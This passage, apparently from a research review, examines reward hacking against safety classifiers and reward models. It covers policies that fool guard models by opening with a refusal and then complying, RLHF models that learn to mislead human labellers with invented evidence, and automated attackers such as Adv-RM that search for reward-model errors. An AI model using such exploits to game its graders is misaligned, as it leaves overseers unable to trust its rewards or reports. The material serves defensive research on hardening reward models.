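| Nemotron Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis 2.0 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

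A refusal had little more effect than any other sentence on the two guards trained on Aegis 2.0 data. The largest versions of Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 were also fairly resistant, at about 6%, while the smallest Llama Guard 3 reached 18%. Smaller guards were generally easier to mislead than larger ones from the same family.

The varied safe responses in Aegis 2.0 are a plausible reason for the difference. A guard trained on many safe responses that aren't refusals is less likely to learn to treat refusals as the mark of safety. But the guards also differ in their base models and training methods, and Feng and colleagues did not retrain one guard on each kind of data. They cut the average rate from 16.4% to 3.4% without new data by switching off between 0.7% and 8.6% of the internal components in each of seven guards, with little effect on ordinary accuracy.

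Human adversaries would be well placed to remove this shortcut, which works like the word "thanks" in the forum example. If annotators had to write harmful responses that the guard passes, adding a refusal would probably be among the first things they tried. The next training set would then contain harmful responses that include a refusal. More disguised prompts would not supply these if the responses still came from models that either refuse or comply.

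The guard-only policy in the Qwen3Guard experiment scored 100% on safety when judged by WildGuard. The shortcut can't explain that score, because the policy also scored 99.7% when judged by Qwen3-235B, which is not a guard model.

### A policy rewarded by WildGuard

The audit did not test whether a policy would learn to exploit this weakness during training. Three months later, Lee, Moon and colleagues published a relevant experiment. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with WildGuard as the reward, in two runs that differed only in their random seed. On harmful prompts, which made up 40% of the total, the reward was one minus WildGuard's probability that the response was harmful. On the other prompts, it was one minus the probability that the response was a refusal. The KL penalty was weak (a coefficient of 0.001).

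Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also scored the responses, but the training did not use their scores. Lee, Moon and colleagues looked for harmful responses that WildGuard had passed with at least 99% confidence, and compared the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299.

Based on gpt-oss's labels, these missed responses rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of all responses to harmful prompts in one run and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other. The second increase could be due to chance. Most of the responses behind the increase begin with a refusal and then provide what the prompt asked for. WildGuard's training data lacks this combination, so the policy probably found the same shortcut that Feng and colleagues had found by hand.

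The policy still became safer overall. The published figures imply that the share of responses gpt-oss classified as harmful fell from roughly 10% to 3% in the first run and from 14% to 3% in the second. But the share of harmful responses that WildGuard confidently passed rose from about a tenth at the start to about 60% or more later on. Results on standard tests were mixed. The success rate of attacks on HarmBench fell from 28.7% to 4.0% and 6.3% in the two runs, while the average harm score on StrongREJECT, another test of harmful requests, rose from 0.018 to 0.046 and 0.031.

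The increase may not be real. Qwen3Guard's labels showed none, and it labelled only 18 of the 310 missed responses from the later steps unsafe. Qwen3Guard may share WildGuard's weakness in a milder form, or gpt-oss may have flagged harmless text, but nobody read these responses to find out. In the runs that used Jev as the reward, two annotators read 60 responses that Jev had passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial, and only 13% ended up with a harmful label. The annotators often disagreed with each other, so such responses may be hard to judge even for careful readers.

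In the runs with Jev, the results also depended on the form of the reward. When the reward was based on Jev's probability, the share of responses that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard labelled harmful fell in all 11 runs. When the researchers rounded the same probability to 0 or 1, that share rose from 2.4% to 3.9% in one run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in another. The classifier and its training data were the same in both cases. A rounded reward is the same for every response that passes, so the policy has no incentive to improve a harmful response that barely passes. The Qwen team's guard-only reward and the one in *MAGIC* both use fixed labels of this kind.

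## Is data from the policy itself more useful than data from human adversaries?

Labels on the policy's current outputs are probably the better protection against reward hacking during training, because they reveal the errors the policy is currently exploiting. Policies have generally done better when their reward models kept receiving such labels. Human adversaries, however, can find kinds of harmful text that the policy rarely writes. A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compares the two sources at equal cost, and several chatbot projects mixed them, so their separate effects are hard to tell apart.

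### The optimizer as adversary

On-policy labelling follows the same steps as adversarial data collection, except that the training algorithm, rather than a person, searches for the classifier's errors. People can then find the errors the policy exploits by labelling a random sample of its outputs.

Suppose that before training, one in 10,000 of the forum policy's replies hides an insult among repeated pleasantries, and the classifier misses it. If people label 1,000 replies at that point, they have less than a 10% chance of seeing one. If training then raises the share to 5%, the next 1,000 labels include about 50 of these replies, which may be enough to correct the classifier. The number of labels for each classifier error is roughly proportional to how often it appears in the policy's replies, but this also means that people can't correct an error until it starts to appear there.

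The optimizer also searches only for text that the classifier scores as safe. If the classifier wrongly scores a good reply as an insult, the policy stops writing such replies, and they disappear from the sample. On-policy labels are therefore better for correcting the classifier when it passes unsafe text than when it rejects safe text. Human annotators can look for both errors, as Vidgen and colleagues' annotators did. A KL penalty or a reward for helpfulness also usually limits how far the policy exploits the classifier, whereas Bukharin and colleagues train policies specifically to attack a reward model.

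### Atari agents and frozen reward models

The earliest evidence comes from video games and simulated robots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents without access to the score. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned from these choices while the agent trained on the model's predictions, and new clips came from the agent's latest play.

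To test whether the timing of the labels mattered, the researchers also trained reward models only on clips from the beginning of training. These and the original reward models received about the same number of labels, 700 for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game, from a program that knew the true score. The reward models with only early labels did poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it endlessly repeated the same volley. Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent's behaviour had moved away from what the early clips showed, so the reward model captured only part of the goal. They conclude that people need to give feedback throughout training.

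A year later, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran a more revealing test on nine games. For each game, they froze the reward model from their most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although these reward models had already learned from as many as 6,800 labels, the new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still learning. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, and the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed.

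Most of the frozen models' labels had been on-policy for a different agent. They had corrected the errors that the first agent ran into, but the second agent found others. Data are on-policy only for a particular policy, so a company that publishes a classifier can't supply on-policy labels for the policies that other people will train against it. This was true of the Dynabench classifier when developers used it as a reward.

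Ibarz and colleagues compare their ongoing labelling to adversarial training, because annotators can mark an exploit as bad as soon as it becomes a noticeable part of the agent's play. They found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. With ongoing labels, performance sometimes fell as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes, but the agents recovered.

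Both teams also searched for errors more deliberately, by training several reward models and requesting labels for the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. Christiano and colleagues found that this made results worse on some tasks, and Ibarz and colleagues found it no better than choosing clips at random. In these experiments, sampling from the current agent seems to have mattered more than picking the hardest cases, though differences between the predictions of a few similar models only roughly indicate where those models are wrong.

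### Weekly retraining for chatbots

Chatbot developers adopted the same practice on a larger scale. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic retrained its reward models and policies about once a week for five weeks. Each week, crowdworkers talked with the latest policies and repeatedly chose the better of two replies. The researchers had found their reward models less reliable at high scores and blamed a lack of high-scoring training data, which a policy trained to score well would produce.

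The newest policies supplied harder examples. The final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices correctly 74% of the time on replies from the original model, 70% on replies chosen by best-of-n sampling, and 67% on replies from the policies trained by reinforcement learning.

Bai and colleagues then trained two reward models, one on 44,000 comparisons of replies from the original model and the other on the same number of comparisons split equally among the three sources. They optimized a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model with identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy optimized against the reward model trained on the mixture. The amount of data can't explain this result, but better labelling might explain part of it, since the researchers suspect that their crowdworkers improved over the course of the project.

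The experiment covered only helpfulness, and none of the 22,000 comparisons in its weekly data came from attempts to provoke harmful replies, so it can't show whether on-policy labels make a safety classifier a better target. Even after retraining, the reward model predicted larger improvements over the course of training than crowdworkers' choices showed. Much of this gap arose because the crowdworkers' conversations differed from the prompts used to measure the reward.

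*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, gives a similar reason for repeated collection. As the chat model improved, its replies changed, and a reward model that hadn't seen the new kind of reply could quickly become inaccurate. Meta therefore collected new comparisons with the latest chat model before each round of training, for a total of more than 1.4 million. The report's account of this process doesn't include an experiment that isolates the benefit of the newer data.

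Meta kept public datasets of other models' replies alongside its own data because the public data did no visible harm and might help the reward model generalize and so prevent reward hacking. That caution seems justified by the Atari results, where labels from one agent's play didn't prepare the reward model for the next agent.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, a 2025 study, measures what repeated retraining does to overoptimization. It uses the gold-reward method, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. The policy has 410 million parameters and most of the proxy reward models have 70 million. Each of the four iterations has the same steps:

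1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model marks the better response in each pair.
3. The researchers combine the new comparisons with earlier ones and train a new proxy reward model, always from the same initial checkpoint.
4. They optimize a policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps of PPO, with a very weak KL penalty.

The researchers ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds. During each optimization run, they tested the policy on 2,000 instructions it had not seen in training.

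In the first iteration, the gold reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 and fell below its starting level. With each further iteration, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed, and the policy reached a higher gold reward at the same divergence. Most methods gained little after the third iteration. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every setup the researchers tried.

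The average scores also didn't show the whole problem. When the researchers compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards, the gap between them grew again at high divergence in every iteration, though it grew fastest in the first.

#### Newer data or more data?

A developer who keeps all the old comparisons has both more data and newer data after every iteration. To separate the effect of quantity from the effect of recency, the study compares three ways of building the training set. The table describes the fourth iteration, with the policy restarted from its first checkpoint each time.

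| Training data for the proxy | Number of comparisons | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| All four batches | About 4,000 | Highest, especially at divergences of 50 to 200 |
| Random sample from all four batches | About 1,000 | Lower, but no collapse |
| Latest batch only (four seeds) | About 1,000 | Slightly lower than the sample, but no collapse |

The last two training sets are no larger than the one in the first iteration, so newer data alone were enough to prevent the collapse. The further improvement from keeping all four batches comes from having more data. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, so going from 1,000 to 4,000 may help an unusual amount. A developer who already has 100,000 comparisons might gain less from adding more.

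The study has no training set of 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy, so it can't show whether three more batches of static data would have done as well as three newer batches.

Although the latest batch comes closest to being purely on-policy, it did no better than the sample, probably because the policy restarts from its first checkpoint in every iteration. Early in each run, it writes much the same responses as the original policy did, and only later writes responses like those in the latest batch. A mixture of old and new batches covers more of the responses the policy writes during a run.

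The researchers also tried to carry information over by combining the reward models. Averaging the scores or parameters of the proxies from all iterations gave results similar to using the newest proxy alone. With larger proxies of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score gave results close to those from keeping all the data.

#### Restarting the policy

Restarting the policy from its first checkpoint in every iteration was the most reliable choice. When the policy instead continued from where the last iteration had ended, it overoptimized again in the second iteration and never recovered, with an average gold reward at or below zero in the third and fourth. Restarted policies whose comparisons were sampled in the same way improved in every iteration.

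Correcting the reward model doesn't automatically correct a policy that has already learned an exploit. The policy's outputs have become less varied, so it seldom samples the better responses that the new reward model would reinforce. Starting each run from a point between the previous run's start and end improved results steadily. This worked better with larger proxy reward models, but it couldn't fix the runs that had overoptimized most.

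The Atari agents recovered from exploits without being restarted, perhaps because new labels arrived throughout training. In this study, however, the policy trained for 6,000 steps between batches, long enough to settle into an exploit. A developer who can collect labels only occasionally should probably stop each run early or restart the policy.

#### Would the process ever finish?

An appendix to the study describes what it would mean for retraining to be complete. Let D(φ) be the distribution of prompts and responses that results when a policy optimizes a reward model with parameters φ. The reward model φ* is called performatively stable if

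φ* = the value of φ that minimizes the average loss(x, y; φ) over (x, y) drawn from D(φ*).

In other words, if the developer optimized a policy against this reward model, labelled the outputs and retrained, they would get the same reward model again. An existing theorem guarantees that repeated retraining makes steady progress toward such a point if the loss is well behaved and a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. The second condition generally fails with PPO, because a slight change in the rewards can make a very different response the best one. On the forum, a small correction to the score for repeated pleasantries might make the policy switch to mock praise, and the next correction might make it switch to something else. Retraining with PPO may therefore converge in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

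### Attacks on the policy by people

Human adversaries can attack the policy directly by choosing prompts for it, and the classifier then learns from the policy's responses. If that policy is the one being trained, the responses are on-policy data as well as adversarially collected.

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, trained DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow in this way. They gave each participant one rule, such as a ban on threats or on financial advice, and asked the participant to steer the conversation so that the chatbot broke it. Participants then judged whether it had. They held 14,576 such conversations with a succession of models. The researchers trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a given reply broke a given rule. The reward included the classifier's average estimate across the rules and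 a score for how much people liked the reply.

The final system also generated eight candidate replies and used the same reward models to choose among them. People who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations, far less often than with the original model. When Glaese and colleagues varied the training, they found that rewarding the policy only for replies that people liked made it break more rules. Adding the rule classifier to the reward reduced violations, as did adding adversarial conversations to the policy's training prompts, and doing both reduced them most.

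The experiment shows that a classifier trained largely on human attacks can be a useful part of a reward, but it doesn't show whether the attacks were necessary, because none of these variants changed the classifier's training data. People also tested Sparrow with the same kind of probing that had produced the training data, so the 8% is weak evidence about exploits that a person wouldn't look for.

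Training brought no clear benefit on five of Sparrow's rules, including the bans on insults, stereotypes and medical advice. One reason the researchers suggest is that they collected less data on these rules to protect participants' wellbeing. Participants gave 562 ratings on the insult rule and found violations in only 14% of them, which is about 80 examples. Sampling the policy's replies to ordinary questions would have produced even fewer, since the original model seldom wrote harmful text unless someone provoked it.

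The study also shows that a developer can direct human adversaries to a particular gap in the data. Participants given a single rule were more likely to elicit a violation of it than participants told generally to provoke harm, even though the general instructions listed the specific rules. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which few people thought of by themselves. A developer can't direct an optimizer this way, because it moves toward whatever earns the highest reward.

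#### Anthropic's red-teaming data

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the larger collection behind Anthropic's early chat models, in which 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to behave badly. After each message they saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. About 80% of the attempts came from roughly 50 people, so the data reflect the habits of a fairly small group.

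The researchers trained a reward model on the choices from nearly 18,000 conversations with a 52-billion-parameter model. They used it to build two kinds of system. The first generated 16 replies and kept the two that scored as least harmful, and the second was a policy trained on the score by reinforcement learning. The first was the hardest to provoke at every size, though often because its replies were evasive. The policies trained by reinforcement learning became harder to provoke as they grew, while models without a reward model did not.

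As with Sparrow, these results show that the complete method works against people who attack it. Ganguli and colleagues had no reward model trained on an equal number of ordinary conversations for comparison, so their results don't isolate the effect of the attacks. The conversations also came from a model that hadn't been through reinforcement learning, so they were adversarial but not on-policy for the final policy.

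Some of the early policies that Bai and colleagues trained using these data gave exaggerated answers to any sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed slight displeasure. The policies' scores on harmful prompts had risen to the top of the range in the training data, where there were few examples, while their scores on ordinary requests stayed well within the range. Labels on the policies' own outputs might have reduced this problem.

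The method of collecting attacks contributed to this. Because crowdworkers always chose the more harmful reply, conversations became more harmful as they went on. The reward model learned what a chatbot shouldn't do, but saw few examples of an excellent answer to a harmful request, such as one that explains the danger and tries to dissuade the person. A flat refusal scored about as well as anything else. The researchers partly fixed this by training on more ordinary requests, and they recommend asking crowdworkers to choose the best reply instead.

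Meta combined the two sources more fully. Its annotators wrote adversarial prompts, its latest chat models answered them, and the annotators chose the better answer. Only the preferred answer was safe in 18% of the resulting safety comparisons, both were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%. More than half therefore included an unsafe answer from Meta's own models. A developer who can have people attack the policy being trained has little reason to choose between human attacks and on-policy data.

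### What an error costs to find

Human adversaries are probably the cheaper source of classifier errors early in training, and the policy's own outputs become cheaper once it has learned an exploit. Suppose that writing and checking one human attack costs as much as labelling four of the policy's outputs, and that one attack in five exposes an error. Each error found this way costs as much as 20 labels. If the classifier misclassifies 0.1% of the policy's outputs before optimization, finding an error by random sampling takes about 1,000 labels. Once the policy has learned an exploit that makes up 40% of its outputs, random sampling finds an error every two or three labels. The two methods cost the same when the classifier misclassifies about 5% of the policy's outputs.

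Under these assumptions, human attacks are more useful before optimization starts, and on-policy labels are more useful once reward hacking has begun. An error found in the policy's outputs is also certain to matter, while the policy may never reach an error that a human attack exposes. However, the 50 examples from a single exploit may all teach the classifier the same thing, while 50 attacks by different people could expose many separate weaknesses.

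Razin and colleagues' comparison of five reward models comes close to an equal-cost test, but it included no human adversaries and no labels from later in training. Adding both would require relatively few changes. Researchers could give two groups of annotators the same budget and have one write attacks while the other labels the policy's latest outputs.

### When the labellers are misled

Both sources depend on people who can recognize an unsafe or incorrect output. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tests what happens when the task is hard enough for people to make mistakes. It compares their judgments with known correct answers, before and after a model is trained on human feedback. Training didn't make the model better at the task, but people approved its wrong answers more often. In question answering, the model learned to select or invent supporting evidence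 and to make consistent arguments with subtle errors, though nobody had designed the reward to encourage this.

More on-policy labels don't solve this problem when labellers approve of the exploit more often than of an honest answer, and can make it worse. Suppose that labellers approve 70% of plain, correct answers and 80% of polished, wrong ones. A reward model that predicts their verdicts perfectly will score the wrong answers higher, and ten times as many labels will only reinforce that ranking. But if labellers approve wrong answers less often than correct ones, on-policy labels still push the policy in the right direction, even if the labellers miss many errors.

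The simulated experiments can't detect this failure, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. Real labels are much less reliable. In a sample of Bai and colleagues' data, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The crowdworkers also often preferred replies with broken web links, although checking a link takes only a moment.

Bai and colleagues found a related weakness when they tested the reward model on two researcher-written answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. In the better answer, the assistant admitted that it didn't know. The other answer was confident and detailed but subtly wrong, and the reward model scored it much higher. The researchers suggest that this happened because the reward model had been trained only on text written by models.

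They could recognize the failure because they had inserted the errors themselves. Human adversarial examples have the same advantage over on-policy data, because the writer knows the correct label. Someone who writes a disguised insult knows it is one, so if the people checking the label call it polite, the disagreement shows that the text can mislead readers. With an output from the policy, no one knows the correct label in advance, so if every labeller is misled in the same way, the mistake goes unnoticed.

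Adversarial projects usually throw this information away. On the forum, a label check like the one Wallace and colleagues used would discard the insults that readers are most likely to miss. A developer could instead send such cases to experts and keep the ones where the experts agree with the writer.

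## Can automated adversaries do the work of the human ones?

Automated adversaries can do much of what human ones do, at least for delaying reward hacking. In the most thorough experiment, retraining a reward model on about 1,000 attacks written by another language model let reinforcement learning run two to three times as long before quality suffered. This experiment is closer to a direct test of adversarial data than the studies of human attackers, because the researchers optimized policies against reward models trained with and without the attacks. But the automated attacker, unlike a human one, closely resembled the policy that later optimized the reward model, and it missed errors that people might find.

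### How Adv-RM finds and repairs errors

Bukharin and colleagues call their method Adv-RM. It develops the idea of adversarial reward functions that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016, but a trained language model searches for the errors and nobody labels them by hand. The method has five steps:

1. Choose two reward models, a target and a reference, and rescale each one's scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
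2. Train an attacker by reinforcement learning, starting from an ordinary chat model, to write responses that the target scores highly and the reference scores poorly.
3. Keep only the attacks that clearly succeed by both standards.
4. Pair each remaining attack with an ordinary response to the same prompt that the target scores above average, and label the ordinary response as preferred.
5. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original training data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it again.

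The attacker's reward for a response is

R(target) − λ · R(reference) if R(target) > T,

R(target) − C otherwise.

T is the average score that the target gives to the chat model's own responses to the prompt. C is a constant chosen so that a response scoring below T always earns less than one scoring above it. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so a low score from the reference raises the reward much more than a high score from the target. With λ = 10, a response that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the reference earns 21, while a response that scores 1 with both earns −9.

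The unequal weights and the threshold both matter. In a simulated setting with a gold reward model, 93% of the attacks on training prompts succeeded by a strict standard. The rate fell to 16% with equal weights for the two reward models and to zero without the threshold. A likely reason is that an attacker without a threshold can earn a high reward by writing terrible text; for example, a response that scores −3 with both models would earn 27.

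The method assumes that a response is probably bad if the reference scores it far lower than the target does. Bukharin and colleagues tested this assumption by measuring the correlation between disagreement and gold reward. It was −0.70 among the attacker's responses but only −0.05 among the chat model's ordinary responses. Disagreement therefore identifies bad responses only when it is extreme, so the researchers keep only attacks whose disagreement is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses.

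### Attacks on three leading reward models

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three reward models that scored near the top of RewardBench. For each method, four annotators compared 50 pairs of responses without knowing which method had produced them. An attack succeeded if the annotators preferred the response that the reward model had scored lower. The table compares Adv-RM with the better of two simpler attacks. One replaces words with synonyms, and the other optimizes an ordinary policy against the reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

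| Reward model | Adv-RM success | Best simpler attack | What the reward model overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | Responses that repeat the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long response |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | Responses without punctuation |

These resemble the repeated pleasantries in the forum example more than the insult about houseplants, so human annotators would probably miss them.

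The attacks hardly transferred from one reward model to another. There was some weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. A developer therefore couldn't rely on attacks found against someone else's reward model and would have to run the attacker again on their own.

The over-optimized policy had a low success rate, and Bukharin and colleagues found that such policies often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Their attacker thus found worse failures than ordinary optimization did in the same experiment, and it wasn't obvious that repairing the failures it found would help an ordinary run.

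### What happened under reinforcement learning

Training on the attacks helped. The researchers trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on a public preference dataset, with and without the attacks, and optimized a chat model of the same size against each. With the hardened reward model, the policy stayed better than the original chat model for two to three times as many steps as with the other reward model. In the simulated setting, the hardened reward model led to a higher gold reward and very little reward hacking.

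Most of the gain from Adv-RM was in resistance to reward hacking. In the simulated setting, the best gold reward reached at any point in training rose only slightly, so Adv-RM would add little for a developer who always knew when to stop training, though developers rarely know this in practice.

Most of this benefit does not show up in accuracy on RewardBench, where the overall score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0 and the score on safety questions fell from 85.4 to 85.1. This agrees with the earlier evidence that reward models of similar accuracy can behave very differently under optimization.

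Training the reward model on about 1,000 attacks gave the best policy, and using more made the policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks are so similar that the reward model overfits to them. Two rounds of attacks worked best, and after the second the attack no longer succeeded. Few serious errors may have remained by then, or this attacker may just have been unable to find them.

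The whole process took 672 hours on A100 GPUs, compared with 224 for ordinary training, because each round requires training an attacker as well as a new reward model.

The main weakness of the real-data experiment is that language models and another reward model judged the policies. One judge, Llama 405B, classified only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model as successful, while human annotators classified 83% as successful. The same Nemotron model was also a judge. These judges could miss the kind of failure that Adv-RM is meant to prevent. The simulated experiment also relied on a model's judgement.

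### Ensembles, pessimism and unrelated responses

Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM with three defences that take less compute. One is an ensemble, which averages the scores of several reward models. Another is a pessimistic ensemble, which Coste and colleagues also studied. It subtracts a multiple of the scores' standard deviation from their average, so a response loses more reward the more its scores differ.

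Suppose three reward models score a forum reply full of repeated pleasantries at 5, 5 and 2, and a useful reply at 3.2, 3.0 and 2.8. The averages are 4 and 3, so an ordinary ensemble ranks the pleasantries higher. A pessimistic ensemble that subtracts one standard deviation from each average gives about 2.6 and 2.8, so it ranks the useful reply higher. But if all three models score the pleasantries at 5, the penalty for disagreement is zero, and the pessimistic ensemble also ranks the pleasantries higher.

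Pessimism also adds mostly noise to the reward on ordinary text, because it penalizes disagreement, which was almost unrelated to quality among the chat model's own responses. Adv-RM uses disagreement only to find extreme cases, then corrects for them in the reward model's training data.

The third defence, RRM, needs no attacker or new labels. It adds training pairs in which a response to the prompt is preferred to a response written for some other prompt. On the forum, if the question were about cats, a friendly reply about bicycle brakes would lose to a proper answer. This trains a reward model to score responses on whether they fit the prompt, rather than on features that look good whatever the prompt.

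In the simulated setting, Adv-RM did as well as or better than all these methods. With real data, RRM was competitive, but training was still more stable with Adv-RM. The advantage over RRM is the best evidence that searching for a reward model's own errors has a benefit that general-purpose extra data does not provide. The two methods can also be combined. The comparison did not include attacks written by people.

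### Does training against one attack protect against others?

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested this for reward models and for the models that rank search results. Its attacks are much simpler than Adv-RM's. Some change characters or words at random, and some use the model's gradients to choose tokens that raise the score. Others replace words with alternatives that a language model finds plausible in context, or insert an unrelated sentence.

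Most of their training methods rest on one rule, which is that damaging a text shouldn't raise its score. During training, they altered each response once and added the penalty

max(0, score of altered text − score of original text)².

The rule gives the correct answer without a human label. They also tried PGD training, which slightly perturbs the model's internal representation of each token, and trained the model to give paraphrases similar scores.

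The test of a reward model with 3 billion parameters used 100 prompts, each with one good response and three bad ones. The attacker could edit a bad response for up to 512 steps, trying 256 candidates at each. It succeeded if the edited response outscored the good one. The attack that inserted sentences succeeded if adding an unrelated sentence to the good response raised its score. The table shows success rates in percent after training at medium strength.

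| Training against | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Character and word edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| Perturbed representations (PGD) | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
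| Paraphrases | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 2.23 |
| All but paraphrases | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

Training against either random edits or gradient-guided swaps, which both produce damaged text, protected fairly well against the other. PGD training helped less, and training on paraphrases hardly helped. Only training on inserted sentences nearly eliminated errors on them. For one kind of search model, training against random edits raised the success rate of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 23.0%.

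The combined method did best overall because its parts correct different weaknesses. It matched or beat each specialized reward model on the attack that model had trained on, and its average accuracy on two benchmarks fell only from 63.3% to 62.9%.

Success rates remain high partly because the attacker has a large budget. Using a search model, Tamber and colleagues show that a weaker attack makes adversarial training look far more effective than it is. They therefore also report how many steps an attack takes, counting each failure as 512 steps. Against the combined reward model, plausible word swaps still succeeded 97% of the time, but the average number of steps rose from 49 to 83.

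Some of those successes may not be errors. In one printed example, the bad response explains how to build a generator of racial slurs. After 195 plausible word swaps, its last steps are warnings that sharing such content is dangerous and that generating racist content is illegal. The harmful earlier steps remain, but the edits have changed the text's meaning as well as its style. A long series of sensible word changes can improve a text this way, though random edits rarely do. People would have to read the results to find out how often this happened.

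A larger reward model isn't automatically harder to fool. Among three versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, inserted sentences fooled the larger versions more often, but the middle version was generally the most robust. As far as Tamber and colleagues knew, none of these models had been adversarially trained.

### Policies trained against the combined reward models

Tamber and colleagues then optimized chat models with 3 and 8 billion parameters against reward models of the same size. They compared an unhardened reward model with combined ones at medium and high strength, under two KL penalties. Policies trained on the hardened reward models drifted less from their starting point, and those trained on the high-strength ones drifted least.

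For the 8-billion-parameter policies, Gemini 3 Flash compared responses to 1,774 prompts in both orders. The table shows how often it preferred each policy.

| Hardening | KL coefficient | Hardened reward model's policy preferred | Unhardened reward model's policy preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.01 | 46.3% | 42.6% |
| Medium | 0.02 | 46.1% | 39.9% |
| High | 0.01 | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| High | 0.02 | 45.8% | 38.9% |

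All four differences in the judge's average scores are statistically significant but small. The scores did not differ significantly between medium and high strength. This is surprising because the high-strength reward model had a worse loss on ordinary held-out data than even the unhardened one. A developer who chose by that loss would have rejected a reward model that produced a better policy.

Tamber and colleagues interpret the results as a reduction in reward hacking, but another of their comparisons makes this less certain. With the unhardened reward model, doubling the KL penalty lowered the policy's win rate against the original chat model from 55.5% to 52.5%. If that policy had been exploiting the reward model heavily, keeping it closer to its starting point should have raised its win rate. The runs may have ended before reward hacking did much damage, in which case the hardened reward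 models probably just measured quality more accurately. Longer runs, with people judging the outputs at several stages, would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Attacks in both directions

Adv-RM searches only for bad responses that score too high. REFORM (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025, *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*) also searches for good responses that score too low. It steers decoding much as FUDGE does, but toward the reward model's errors.

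To find a good response with a low score, the method starts from a policy trained to write preferred responses. At each step it chooses from the policy's five most likely tokens, favouring those that lower the reward, with an adjustment to keep the text fluent. To find a bad response with a high score, it starts from a policy trained on reversed preferences and favours tokens that raise the reward. The starting policy is supposed to guarantee that the response is good or bad, and the choice of tokens makes the reward model score it wrongly.

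Pathmanathan and Huang applied this to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already ranked most confidently. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, this increased the training set from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, while their version of RRM used 340,296. They then tested the reward models on responses with added verbiage, capitalized harmful words, repeated phrases or misspellings. On average, REFORM's reward model lost less accuracy than the ordinary one or RRM's, although it did slightly worse on capitalization.

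Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on the Anthropic data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. With 512 test pairs each, these drops could be due to chance. But the result depended on training a new reward model from scratch. When the researchers instead trained the existing model further on the new pairs, its accuracy on BeaverTails fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

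A Gemini model rated policies optimized against the hardened reward model about as fluent as before and somewhat less harmful, both with best-of-16 sampling and with PPO. However, best-of-16 applies little optimization pressure and the researchers stopped PPO early, so the experiment provides little evidence about heavy optimization.

Some of the automatic labels are also doubtful. In one printed example, the "good" response explains how to steal personal data, and the "bad" response gives similar advice with misspellings. A reward model trained on that pair learns about spelling but not about whether to help with the theft. The "good" response came from the original dataset, so that dataset's flaws carry over into the attacker's examples. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest adding a round in which people label the discovered failures.

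### A separate detector of exploits

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a second network to recognize when a policy is exploiting it. A policy called the Hacker learns to get high scores from the reward model. A classifier called the Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker's reward also increases when the Auditor mistakes an exploit for a good response, so each has to adapt to the other.

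The Auditor then stays fixed while a new policy trains on the reward

R · A^γ,

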